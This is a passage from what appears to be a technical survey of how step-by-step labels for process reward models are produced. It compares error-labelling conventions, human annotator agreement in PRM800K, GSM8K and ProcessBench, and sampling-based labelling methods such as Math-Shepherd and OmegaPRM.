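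They also excuse some original errors. They told the models that produced the first labels to mark a false claim as correct unless a later step relies on it to reach the final answer or it appears in that answer. The instructions call this the ProcessBench convention, but Zheng and colleagues' published definition makes no such exception for wrong calculations. A benchmark that ignores unused errors will find fewer solutions that reach the correct answer but contain an error.

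None of these rules was designed mainly for long reasoning traces, in which models often make a mistake, notice it and recover. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) wrote two rules for this situation. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. The original mistaken step stays incorrect even if the model later recovers.

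Yang and colleagues also showed that existing PRMs had trouble with such recoveries. They tested three PRMs on solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and some containing an error that the model later corrected. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%.

Fan and colleagues use a similar rule for agents. Steps that depend on an error count as wrong until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask. An appropriate correction earns +1, even though the damage may remain in a case like the email.

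### The cosine solution under each rule

The table applies these rules to the five steps of the cosine solution. Only the first column of labels comes from ProcessBench itself.

| Step | First error only | Strict | Local validity | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cosine repeats every 360° | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 1: cos 568° = cos 208° | correct | correct | correct | correct |
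| 2: cos 208° = cos(−28°) | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3: cos(−28°) = cos 28° | no label | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| 4: *n* = 28 | no label | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

The rules differ on step 3. Under the strict and self-correction rules it is incorrect, since the model needed the cosine of −28° only because of its mistake. Under the local rule it is probably correct, because the equation is true whether or not step 2 is. Step 4 is incorrect even under the local rule, because the answer 28 follows only if the false identity holds. The same solution therefore has a step accuracy of 40% under the strict and self-correction rules and 60% under the local rule.

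Even the local label is debatable. Under Zhao and colleagues' annotation rule, a later step's label depends on whether the step uses the earlier error as a premise, and step 3 does not. But they prompt the critic models they test to judge whether the step moves back towards the right answer or continues along the wrong path, and step 3 continues along the wrong path. A critic that followed the prompt could therefore contradict a label that followed the annotation rule.

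Suppose the model had added a step 5: "cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so the identity was wrong. In fact cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so *n* = 152." Under the self-correction rule, this step is correct and steps 2 to 4 remain incorrect. The first-error label is still 2, as it would be if the model had stopped at 28.

Under the strict rule, it is unclear whether the new step is correct. It does not derive from the mistake, so it should count as correct. However, the prompt that Pandit and colleagues give to automated graders also requires each step to be consistent with all previous ones, and a correction necessarily contradicts what it corrects. Zhao and colleagues would accept the correction. Taken literally, their exception for unused errors might even make step 2 count as correct, because the final answer would no longer depend on the false identity.

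The self-correction rule seems the most informative for a reasoning trace, because it distinguishes a model that corrects its mistake from one that keeps building on it. There is a good case for applying the strict rule to a submitted solution, which should no longer contain false starts.

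## How people label steps and how far they agree

Two careful people can apply the same rule to the same solution and still disagree about which step is the first to go wrong. How often they disagree depends on who the annotators are, what the researchers show them and which solutions they label. Three large annotation projects made different choices about these.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) | Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) |
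|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH | Four sets, from grade school to olympiad |
| Main purpose of the labels | Training a PRM and measuring flawed correct answers | Training a PRM | Testing automated graders |
| Entry requirement | At least 3 of 4 test solutions right | At least 75% agreement on 30 test questions | Doctoral-level mathematics, an exam and a tutorial |
| Shown to annotators | Reference solution | Final answer only | Reference solution and final answer |
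| Label | First major mistake | Positive, neutral or negative | First error |
| Size | 1,560 training solutions | About 75,000 solutions | 3,400 solutions |

### Recruitment and instructions

Uesato and colleagues found most volunteers unsuitable for labeling even grade-school math solutions. They tested 91 candidates on model solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to judge at least three of four solutions correctly, and only 21 joined the annotator pool.

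These annotators read a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake. A step qualified if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The researchers converted each mark into labels for all the steps, so the 9,856 step labels in the training set come from judgements of 1,560 solutions. At first they also asked annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step, but they stopped because they could not explain the task precisely enough or easily measure agreement on it.

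For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to judge each step separately. Under their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress, and every other step is negative. A correct calculation that a reader cannot easily check is therefore negative too. In one PRM800K solution, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller marked an opening step that only restated the task as neutral, and the claim that 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴ as negative (the product is 320,000).

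In the first phase of the project, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were negative. The alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

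Zheng and colleagues set the highest entry requirement for annotators because most of their problems came from competitions. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still found many of the problems difficult.

### Quality control

To find unreliable annotators, Uesato and colleagues had a second person label 20% of the training problems. They then removed all the work of anyone who agreed with the other annotator less than 75% of the time, which excluded four of the 21 annotators and 21% of the training data. The researchers checked the disputed cases and found that these four had typically made errors. For the smaller validation set, two people labelled every solution and the researchers settled the disagreements.

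Lightman and colleagues compared labellers with the research team instead of with one another. The researchers marked which steps in some solutions a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, and labellers had to match these marks on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. In each of the ten rounds of the second phase, 10 to 20 control problems appeared at random among the ordinary ones. The researchers used the results to remove labellers whose work had got worse and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

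The researchers collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. They excluded control questions and steps where the labeller could not complete the task, so the share of labels removed is not an error rate. The 75% threshold was the minimum rate at which a labeller had to match the researchers' judgement. It does not show how often two labellers would have agreed on an ordinary solution.

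### Choosing which solutions people read

Human labels are expensive (a later section gives hours and costs), so it matters which solutions people label. Lightman and colleagues reasoned that a PRM learns little from obvious errors, so they looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their current best PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, and a human label should correct it. This is a form of active learning, in which researchers use the model being trained to help select its training examples. After each round, they retrained the PRM on the new labels, generated new solutions and selected again.

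The selection lowered the share of solutions that ended correctly from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second, and the overall share was 14.2%. Most individual steps were still correct (73.1%), because a solution with a wrong answer often begins with several sound steps.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that active selection is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions uniformly, meaning that a PRM needs about 2.6 times fewer labelled solutions to reach the same performance. They could not afford to test this with people, so they ran a smaller simulation:

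1. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
3. They chose a training set in which 80% were the most convincing wrong-answer solutions and 20% were the most convincing of the rest.
4. Their large PRM labelled the chosen solutions in place of human annotators.
5. They trained further small PRMs on these labels and compared how quickly performance improved with and without active selection.

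The 2.6-fold figure therefore depends on labels from a model that may make different mistakes from people. The simulation also kept the selector fixed. When the researchers retrained it between rounds, as they had done in the real project, training became unstable and the results were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help but had no concrete evidence that it would.

Because PRM800K's solutions were actively selected, its error rate is a poor guide to how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use. The selection rule favours solutions with wrong final answers, so the dataset contains few that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. The GSM8K results show that human judgement is least consistent on solutions of this kind. The small minority of PRM800K solutions with correct answers are there because the researchers added them deliberately or because the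 automatic answer check failed.

### Locating an error and judging a whole solution

Uesato and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time on the training data, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. On the evaluation data, where every solution had a correct final answer, annotators agreed on whether the whole solution was valid 87% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.34.

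The percentages are similar, so most of the difference in kappa comes from chance agreement. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the whole-solution judgement, chance agreement is (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 80%. For locating the first error, the same calculation gives about 6%, though this is imprecise because the published figures are rounded. The value is low because two people who guess will seldom pick the same step.

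An 80% chance level also implies that the annotators rejected few solutions. If both rejected the same share, it was about 11%, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. Out of 100 solutions, they would have disagreed on 13 and both rejected four or five. Most of the solutions that one annotator considered flawed therefore looked acceptable to the other. The most extreme case was the model with the lowest rate of flawed correct answers, where 6.8% of the solutions were rejected by at least one annotator and none by both.

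Uesato and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to the kind of solution, since a wrong final answer usually comes from a fairly clear mistake, whereas an error that doesn't change the final answer can be subtle. In one of their examples, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows. The model writes that "for every 10 feet" the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres, which is the amount per foot. An annotator marked this step as the first error, but another reader might see the right number and treat the wrong distance as a slip.

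Two other differences make the comparison less direct. The training figure is somewhat too high because it comes from the same double-labelled problems used to exclude inconsistent annotators. The researchers expect this effect to be small, since most annotators were either clearly consistent or clearly inconsistent. The low kappa on the evaluation data also partly reflects how rarely annotators rejected a solution. It is still a serious problem for anyone counting correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, because that count depends on these rare rejections.

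### Agreement on harder problems

ProcessBench seems to show the opposite pattern, with more agreement on sound solutions than on flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues first had three experts label each solution. If the three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth, until three chose the same label. The table gives the share of the published solutions on which the first three experts were unanimous. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the two hardest sets.

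| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Uesato and colleagues compared a training set that included many wrong final answers with an evaluation set that had only correct ones, while Zheng and colleagues grouped solutions by the experts' eventual verdict. Experts agree on a sound solution when they find no error, but to agree on a flawed one they must find an error and place it at the same step. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average, and two experts who both notice a mistake but place it one step apart count as disagreeing.

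Flawed solutions to harder problems are also harder to judge, because more of them reach the correct final answer and so lack an obvious sign of error. Only 7 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions had correct final answers, compared with 259 of 759, or about a third, in Omni-MATH.

But even on GSM8K, the ProcessBench experts agreed less than Uesato and colleagues' annotators. If every pair among three annotators agrees 92% of the time, all three agree at least 88% of the time, because any split involves at least two disagreeing pairs. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the first three experts were unanimous on only about 81% of the published solutions. This may be partly because Uesato and colleagues removed their least consistent annotators and asked only for major mistakes, while ProcessBench also counts missing justifications that affect validity. The solutions also came from different models.

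Physicists had similar trouble locating errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected model solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. In a pilot, six annotators independently judged the same 18 solutions. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed.

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
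| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| Location of the first error, within one step | 64.3% |
| Exact location of the first error | 43.4% |

In discussion, the annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims made along the way as errors, but not the abandoned attempt itself. They also removed two other questions, about a solution's coherence and the type of error. Annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of cases, so the answers to that question provided almost no information.

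Two annotators can agree on most steps and still disagree about many solutions. If they agree on 95% of steps and their disagreements are independent, they will disagree on at least one step in about 23% of five-step solutions. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) reports a similar contrast for questions that require several linked inferences. Raw agreement was at least 95.0% on every yes-or-no judgement, but disputes over whether a step was sound affected 595 responses, or 22.9%.

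### Discarding disputed solutions

Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if five experts had read it and no three agreed on a label, for example when the votes split 2–2–1. They also discarded the solutions, under 1%, that the experts judged sound even though the final answer did not match the reference. In total, they discarded about 30% of the labelled solutions.

The agreement rates above exclude discarded solutions. Across all four sets, the first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the published solutions, but on only roughly 46% of all the solutions they read, including the discarded ones. For 26.6% of the published Omni-MATH solutions with errors, it took a fifth expert to reach three matching votes, so two of the five experts had rejected the label that the benchmark treats as correct.

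Removing disputed cases makes a benchmark cleaner but probably easier, because graders face fewer of the borderline steps that experts disagree on. A high score then shows mainly that a grader can handle cases on which people can agree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may involve the hardest problems, which would bias the selection, and may have been beyond the annotators' abilities.

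Discarding solutions that experts disagree on can also change the apparent frequency of errors. Suppose experts read 50 sound and 50 flawed solutions, and agree on 45 of the sound ones and 25 of the flawed ones. They discard the other 30, and the share with an error falls from 50% to 36% (25 of 70). In ProcessBench, flawed solutions did need more experts to reach agreement, so the discarded group probably contains a disproportionate number of them. If so, the benchmark understates how often solutions with correct answers in its original pool contained flawed steps.

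One way to keep more of the difficult cases is to have annotators discuss their disagreements. Sun and colleagues showed each of their three annotators the conflicting labels and the reasons for them, let them change their minds or argue back, and then kept the labels with majority support. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague, so agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked alone.

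Another option is to have one more person settle disagreements. In the work on linked inferences, a seventh annotator judged every disputed response, following the same procedure as the first two. Yeadon and colleagues combined the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. This method kept the hard cases but left many of them to one person's judgement. The lead author set 42 of the 237 labels overall, and 16 of the 24 for flawed correct answers.

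A benchmark can also record disagreement among annotators. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes two ways to do this: asking models to predict the distribution of labels from trustworthy annotators, or accepting any answer that such annotators support. If experts split between two adjacent steps, a grader could earn credit for naming either one. This seems fairer than forcing a single answer when an error spans both steps. It would work less well if the minority had misread the algebra, so researchers would still need to look at why the experts disagreed.

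### Whether annotators should see the answer

The three projects gave their annotators different amounts of help. Zheng and colleagues found that experts who were unsure how to solve a problem hesitated over the labels, which made their work slower and worse. The team therefore gave annotators both the reference solution and the answer, but told them to check every step of the model's solution. Lightman and colleagues provided only the final answer, which can help annotators notice their own misunderstandings. They withheld the reference solution so that annotators would not favour one way of solving the problem.

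Uesato and colleagues' GSM8K study gives that concern some support. Annotators could see the reference solution when they rewrote faulty steps, and some of their corrections stayed too close to it even though the model had been following a different, valid approach. The same habit could lead annotators to reject an unfamiliar method, but the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

Knowing whether the final answer is right can also influence a reader, who may check less carefully if it is right and has a reason to keep looking for the error if it is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on eight language models. When the final answer was wrong, telling the models the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by about 30 percentage points. It brought no detectable improvement on flawed solutions whose final answer was right. People may behave differently,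 but the researchers acknowledge a related weakness in their own reference labels, since access to the answers could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that ended correctly.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Of 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. An annotator who trusts such an answer may look for a nonexistent error in a sound solution, or accept a flawed solution that reaches the same wrong answer.

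One compromise is to reveal information in stages. The annotators in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* made four passes in a fixed order and received more information as they went. Zhao and colleagues use instructions for a similar purpose. Their annotators must base every label on the recording, the question and the step itself, and may not justify a step from the known answer. For difficult mathematics, it is probably best to have annotators record one label before seeing the reference and another afterwards. They would still get the help that Zheng and colleagues' experts needed, and comparing the two labels would show how often the answer changed a verdict. None of the three large projects measured that effect on its annotators.

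### Errors in the published labels

Annotators can agree on a wrong label if they all overlook the same mistake. There is little independent evidence on how many labels in these three datasets are wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some error locations in ProcessBench may be inaccurate, particularly for the olympiad problems.

Uesato and colleagues published five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had marked as flawed despite their correct final answers, and disagreed with one of the labels. In that case, the annotator had rejected a solution to a problem about two people catching fish because of a blank step just before the final answer. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but this one shows that annotators can label a formatting accident as a reasoning error.

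The closest thing to an audit of PRM800K's labels comes from researchers who reused them. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) added more detailed labels for mathematical accuracy, consistency and overall correctness. If a step had a negative human label but positive labels in all three new categories, the researchers removed it from their training data. They treated such conflicts as a quality problem, but some of the human labels may have been right, because PRM800K's instructions allow a negative label for a step that is unreasonable or hard to verify, even if it contains no false statement.

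Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) directly reviewed expert grading of whole proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They had language models check olympiad proofs repeatedly and reject a proof as soon as one check found an error. They then examined proofs that human graders had accepted and a model had rejected. Of 20 such cases with GPT-5, they judged that nine contained a critical error the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and in two the model's objection was nonsense. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

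Huang and colleagues reviewed only disagreements, so these numbers do not give an overall error rate for the human grades. They also had an interest in the outcome, because every missed error they confirmed made their method look better. Still, the review shows that any benchmark with human labels will count a model's correct finding as a false alarm when the annotators missed the mistake.

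## Estimating step labels by sampling continuations

If researchers know a problem's final answer, they can produce step labels without human annotators. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks each final answer. The share of continuations that reach the right answer is the continuation estimate. It measures the chance of still reaching the right answer, which doesn't always match whether the step is valid.

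### The Math-Shepherd method

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they give a model, the "completer", the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer writes *N* different endings, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

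soft label = (completions with the correct answer) / *N*

hard label = 1 if at least one completion has the correct answer, otherwise 0

If 3 of 8 completions succeed, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The table applies both formulas to invented counts for the earlier cosine solution, whose correct answer is 152.

| Step | Completions that reach 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
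|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cosine repeats every 360° | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1: cos 568° = cos 208° | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 2: cos 208° = cos(−28°) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3: cos(−28°) = cos 28° | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: *n* = 28 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The human experts placed the first error at step 2, but the hard labels place it at step 3 because one completion corrected the false identity and reached the correct answer.

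Wang, Li and colleagues used 8 completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. To check the method, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and *N* = 4, the hard labels were right for 86% of these steps. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85.0%, and a rule that matched the numbers in each step against a reference solution reached 75.0%.

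The hard labels became less accurate with more completions, which the researchers attribute to false positives. Suppose a completer recovers from a certain wrong step in 10% of its attempts. The step gets a positive hard label if any attempt succeeds, so the probability of a false positive with *N* completions is 1 − 0.9^*N*, or 34% for 4 completions, 57% for 8 and 81% for 16.

Soft labels came closer to the human labels as *N* increased, but they are imprecise when *N* is small. If 3 of 8 completions succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 9% to 76%. Larger completers also gave better labels, and a completer whose training data excluded the test questions did markedly worse.

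### Fewer samples through binary search

Testing a ten-step solution with 8 completions per step takes 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that looks only for the first error.

The algorithm starts by sampling completions from the middle of the solution. If at least one succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If every completion fails, it searches the first half. In the paper's example, the success rate is 25% after step 4, 50% after step 6 and zero after step 7, so the algorithm places the first error at step 7. With 8 completions per test, this takes 24 completions, whereas testing the steps in order would take 56. For a solution of *M* steps and *k* completions per test, the number of completions grows in proportion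 to *k* log *M* instead of *kM*.

Binary search relies on each test being right. If all eight completions fail after a valid step, the algorithm searches the wrong half of the solution and cannot go back. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such mistakes by removing questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

OmegaPRM also reuses its completions. A completion sampled after step 4 shares its first four steps with the original solution and then continues differently, so it can be searched for a first error of its own. The solutions to one problem therefore form a tree that branches wherever the completer started a new ending. To decide which completion to search next, the algorithm calculates a priority:

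priority = 0.5^(1 − *c*) × 0.9^(length / 500)

Here *c* is the continuation estimate at the point where the completion branched off, and length is measured in tokens. A 500-token completion has a priority of 0.76 if *c* is 0.75 and 0.54 if *c* is 0.25. The formula favours completions from promising starting points, where a wrong answer is a sign of an avoidable mistake. Luo and colleagues took this idea from the "convincing wrong-answer solutions" that Lightman and colleagues chose for human labelling. A separate bonus steers the search towards parts of the tree it has rarely visited.

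With the same computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and step-by-step testing produced 200,000, a 75-fold difference. The gain in useful information is probably smaller, because labels from the same tree share much of their text. OmegaPRM can also cut a solution at any token, so a "step" may end in the middle of an equation. It stops dividing when a piece is shorter than about a sixteenth of an average solution.

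### Chance of success and validity

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs from value models. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed. Continuation estimates are training data for a value model, although researchers often use them to train PRMs.

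The two quantities can differ in either direction. A completer can repair a wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the completer reaches the right answer despite an obvious error in step 6. A valid step in a hard problem may also lead mostly to failures. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from such a step, there is a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance that all eight completions fail and the hard label marks the step incorrect.

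Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give a formal definition of step correctness that would connect validity to eventual success. Let φ be 1 if a solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Every step is either correct or incorrect, and two axioms hold:

1. If every step of a solution is correct, then φ = 1.
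2. If any step of a solution is incorrect, then φ = 0.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a step is correct exactly when the solution up to that point has a non-zero probability of ending in the correct answer. The hard label tests this condition with a limited number of samples.

A solution that reaches the correct answer despite an incorrect step violates the second axiom. In the face-mask solution from the first section, the final answer of 12 is correct, so φ = 1. The axiom then implies that the solution contains no incorrect step, but its second line contains the false statement that there are 2 days in a day.

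More sampling would not solve this problem. If a solution contains a flawed step but still reaches the right answer, each of its steps has a non-zero probability of leading to that answer, so the definition counts them all as correct. The last step also gets a soft label of 1, because nothing remains to complete and the answer is right. Continuation estimates therefore cannot show how often correct answers are reached through flawed steps.

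The condition is also very weak for language models. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every continuation some probability, including those that reject the previous step and start again. With unlimited samples, almost any step would count as correct, which is consistent with the falling accuracy that Wang, Li and colleagues observed.

The estimate is still useful for guiding a model towards right answers while it is writing, because the chance of success is the relevant quantity for that purpose. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues on MATH problems, estimates of that chance guided the model better than predictions of step correctness did.

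### Sampled, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. In the closest comparison, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling eight completions per step and once by asking a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step. The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench, including its easiest and hardest sets. The last column shows how often the final answer was right when each PRM chose one of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

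| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampling, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave the best average on ProcessBench with the least data. This comparison is less controlled than the one between sampling and the model judge, because the human labels come from PRM800K, which contains different solutions. But all of PRM800K's problems come from MATH, so training on similar problems does not explain its lead on the harder olympiad sets.

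Sampled labels worked best on GSM8K, probably because a completer usually succeeds from a valid step in an easy problem. They did much worse on Omni-MATH, where the PRM trained on the new sampled labels accepted only 54.4% of the error-free solutions and found the first error in 12.1% of the flawed ones, compared with 95.4% and 22.3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. Many valid steps in hard training problems may have received negative labels, which would explain the low acceptance rate.

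The order is different in the last column, where the new sampled labels come first and human labels third. This test checks only final answers, so a PRM can score well by predicting success even if it overlooks flawed reasoning. The differences are also small, and none of the four PRMs did better than choosing the most common answer among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time.

The contrast is clearest on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach a correct final answer but contain an error in their steps. On average across the four sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while the PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

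### Keeping labels on which two methods agree

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if sampling and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and significantly better than one trained on all the sampled labels.

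The team then used the same approach to train the PRMs it released. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average balanced F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels and 61.2 for the much larger model that had served as the judge. The PRM therefore learned more from the filtered labels than how to copy the judge.

Filtering cannot remove mistakes that both methods make. If a solution reaches the right answer through a subtle error, sampling may label every step correct and the judge may miss the error too, so the solution stays in the training data as an error-free example. The filter probably also removes many difficult cases, much as ProcessBench excluded solutions its experts could not agree on.

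Studies disagree on whether soft or hard labels are better, and filtering also affected the comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a step's correctness should not depend on future success, and that giving a valid step a soft label below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to separate good steps from bad ones.

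They also tried requiring more than one successful completion before accepting a step. Performance fell as the threshold rose from 1/8 to 7/8, and the best rule was to reject a step only if all eight completions failed.

### Thresholds that account for difficulty

A fixed threshold treats easy and hard problems alike. Sun and colleagues instead divide the continuation estimate after a step by the estimate from the problem alone. They call this ratio the step's contribution and mark the step incorrect if the ratio is 0.5 or less.

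In the cosine example, suppose 5 of 8 completions from the problem alone succeed. Step 1 then has a contribution of (3/8) / (5/8) = 0.6 and passes, while step 2 has a contribution of 0.2 and correctly fails. But if 7 of 8 had succeeded, step 1 would have a contribution of only 0.43 and would fail despite being valid, because the ratio adjusts for difficulty but still measures the chance of success.

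Sun and colleagues chose the threshold after examining 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K, so their method uses some human judgement. They also replace simple counts with a perplexity-based measure meant to reflect how likely the successful completions are. Perplexity is higher for text to which a model assigns lower probability, and the published formula weights each completion by the logarithm of its perplexity. Less probable completions therefore count for more, which seems to work against the measure's purpose.

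Their search is a variant of binary search that starts at an earlier step in hard problems, where they found that errors tend to come sooner. It also samples fewer completions for easy problems. On 800 flawed solutions, it generated 64% fewer tokens than testing the steps in order, compared with 45% fewer for ordinary binary search. Most of the further reduction came from adjusting the number of completions, since the two searches tested almost the same number of steps.

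The resulting dataset has only 50,000 labelled steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter PRM trained on it scored 35.5 on ProcessBench. The same model scored 26.6 when trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 41.1 when trained on PRM800K.

### Labels from a model's probabilities

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, largely avoid writing completions. They measure how much a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the right answer and to several wrong ones:

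score = [log *p*(right answer | problem, step) − log *p*(right answer | problem)] − average of the same difference for the wrong answers

Suppose step 2 of the cosine solution lowers the probability of 152 from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the probability of the wrong answer 28 from 0.2 to 0.4. With natural logarithms and only this one wrong answer, the score is −0.69 − 0.69, or about −1.39. A step that had the opposite effect would score +1.39, and one that changed nothing would score zero. The method needs the wrong answers, since a PRM trained without them was worse than chance at ranking correct steps above incorrect ones.

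Compared with sampling 8 completions per step, this method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens. It also raised the resulting PRM's average on ProcessBench from 27.7 to 34.6 and its score on PRMBench from 38.8 to 58.75. The scores for both methods are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues chose the PRMs' decision thresholds to give the best result on each test set. The method still requires the right answer, and it can give a high score to a false step that makes that answer more likely.

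Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drop the assumption that an error is permanent. Their PRM predicts two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a valid line of reasoning, and that it repairs an invalid one. If *g* is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then:

new *g* = *g* × (1 − break probability) + (1 − *g*) × repair probability

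Suppose *g* is 1 and a step with a break probability of 0.9 lowers it to 0.1. If a later step has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of zero, *g* rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The PRM can therefore learn from a correct final answer without treating every earlier step as valid.

This handles the cosine solution with an added correction better than the face-mask solution, where the model never withdraws the false statement. A correct final answer in the face-mask solution would still train the PRM to treat the reasoning as having ended in a valid state. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by training on final-answer labels that a language model has filtered, together with human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K.

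*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible position of the first error without human step labels or reference answers. For each position, the method places a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the error itself, then reads off the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. Suppose the probabilities of a plus sign after the steps of a three-step solution are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. A first error at step 2 scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, higher than an error at step 1 (0.1), an error at step 3 (0.135) or no error (0.135). The paper adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which ranks the options in the same order.

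The method scores several solutions together, so that those already labeled serve as examples for the next. The joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution had the same label, so the researchers added a correction. They then trained a PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. On ProcessBench, the PRM did up to 15 percentage points better than the same base model scoring each solution separately.

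Unlike sampling, this approach has the model judge directly whether a step looks correct, so it could also apply to problems without a single final answer to check. But because the labels come entirely from the model's judgement, the training data will not correct the model if it consistently accepts a false identity.

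## Process reward models, critic models and formal checkers

A PRM is a language model trained to predict a label at the end of each step, regardless of where its training labels came from. Critic models are also language models. Formal checkers instead pass each step to a logic program, after the step has been translated into a language the program can process.

### How a PRM scores each step

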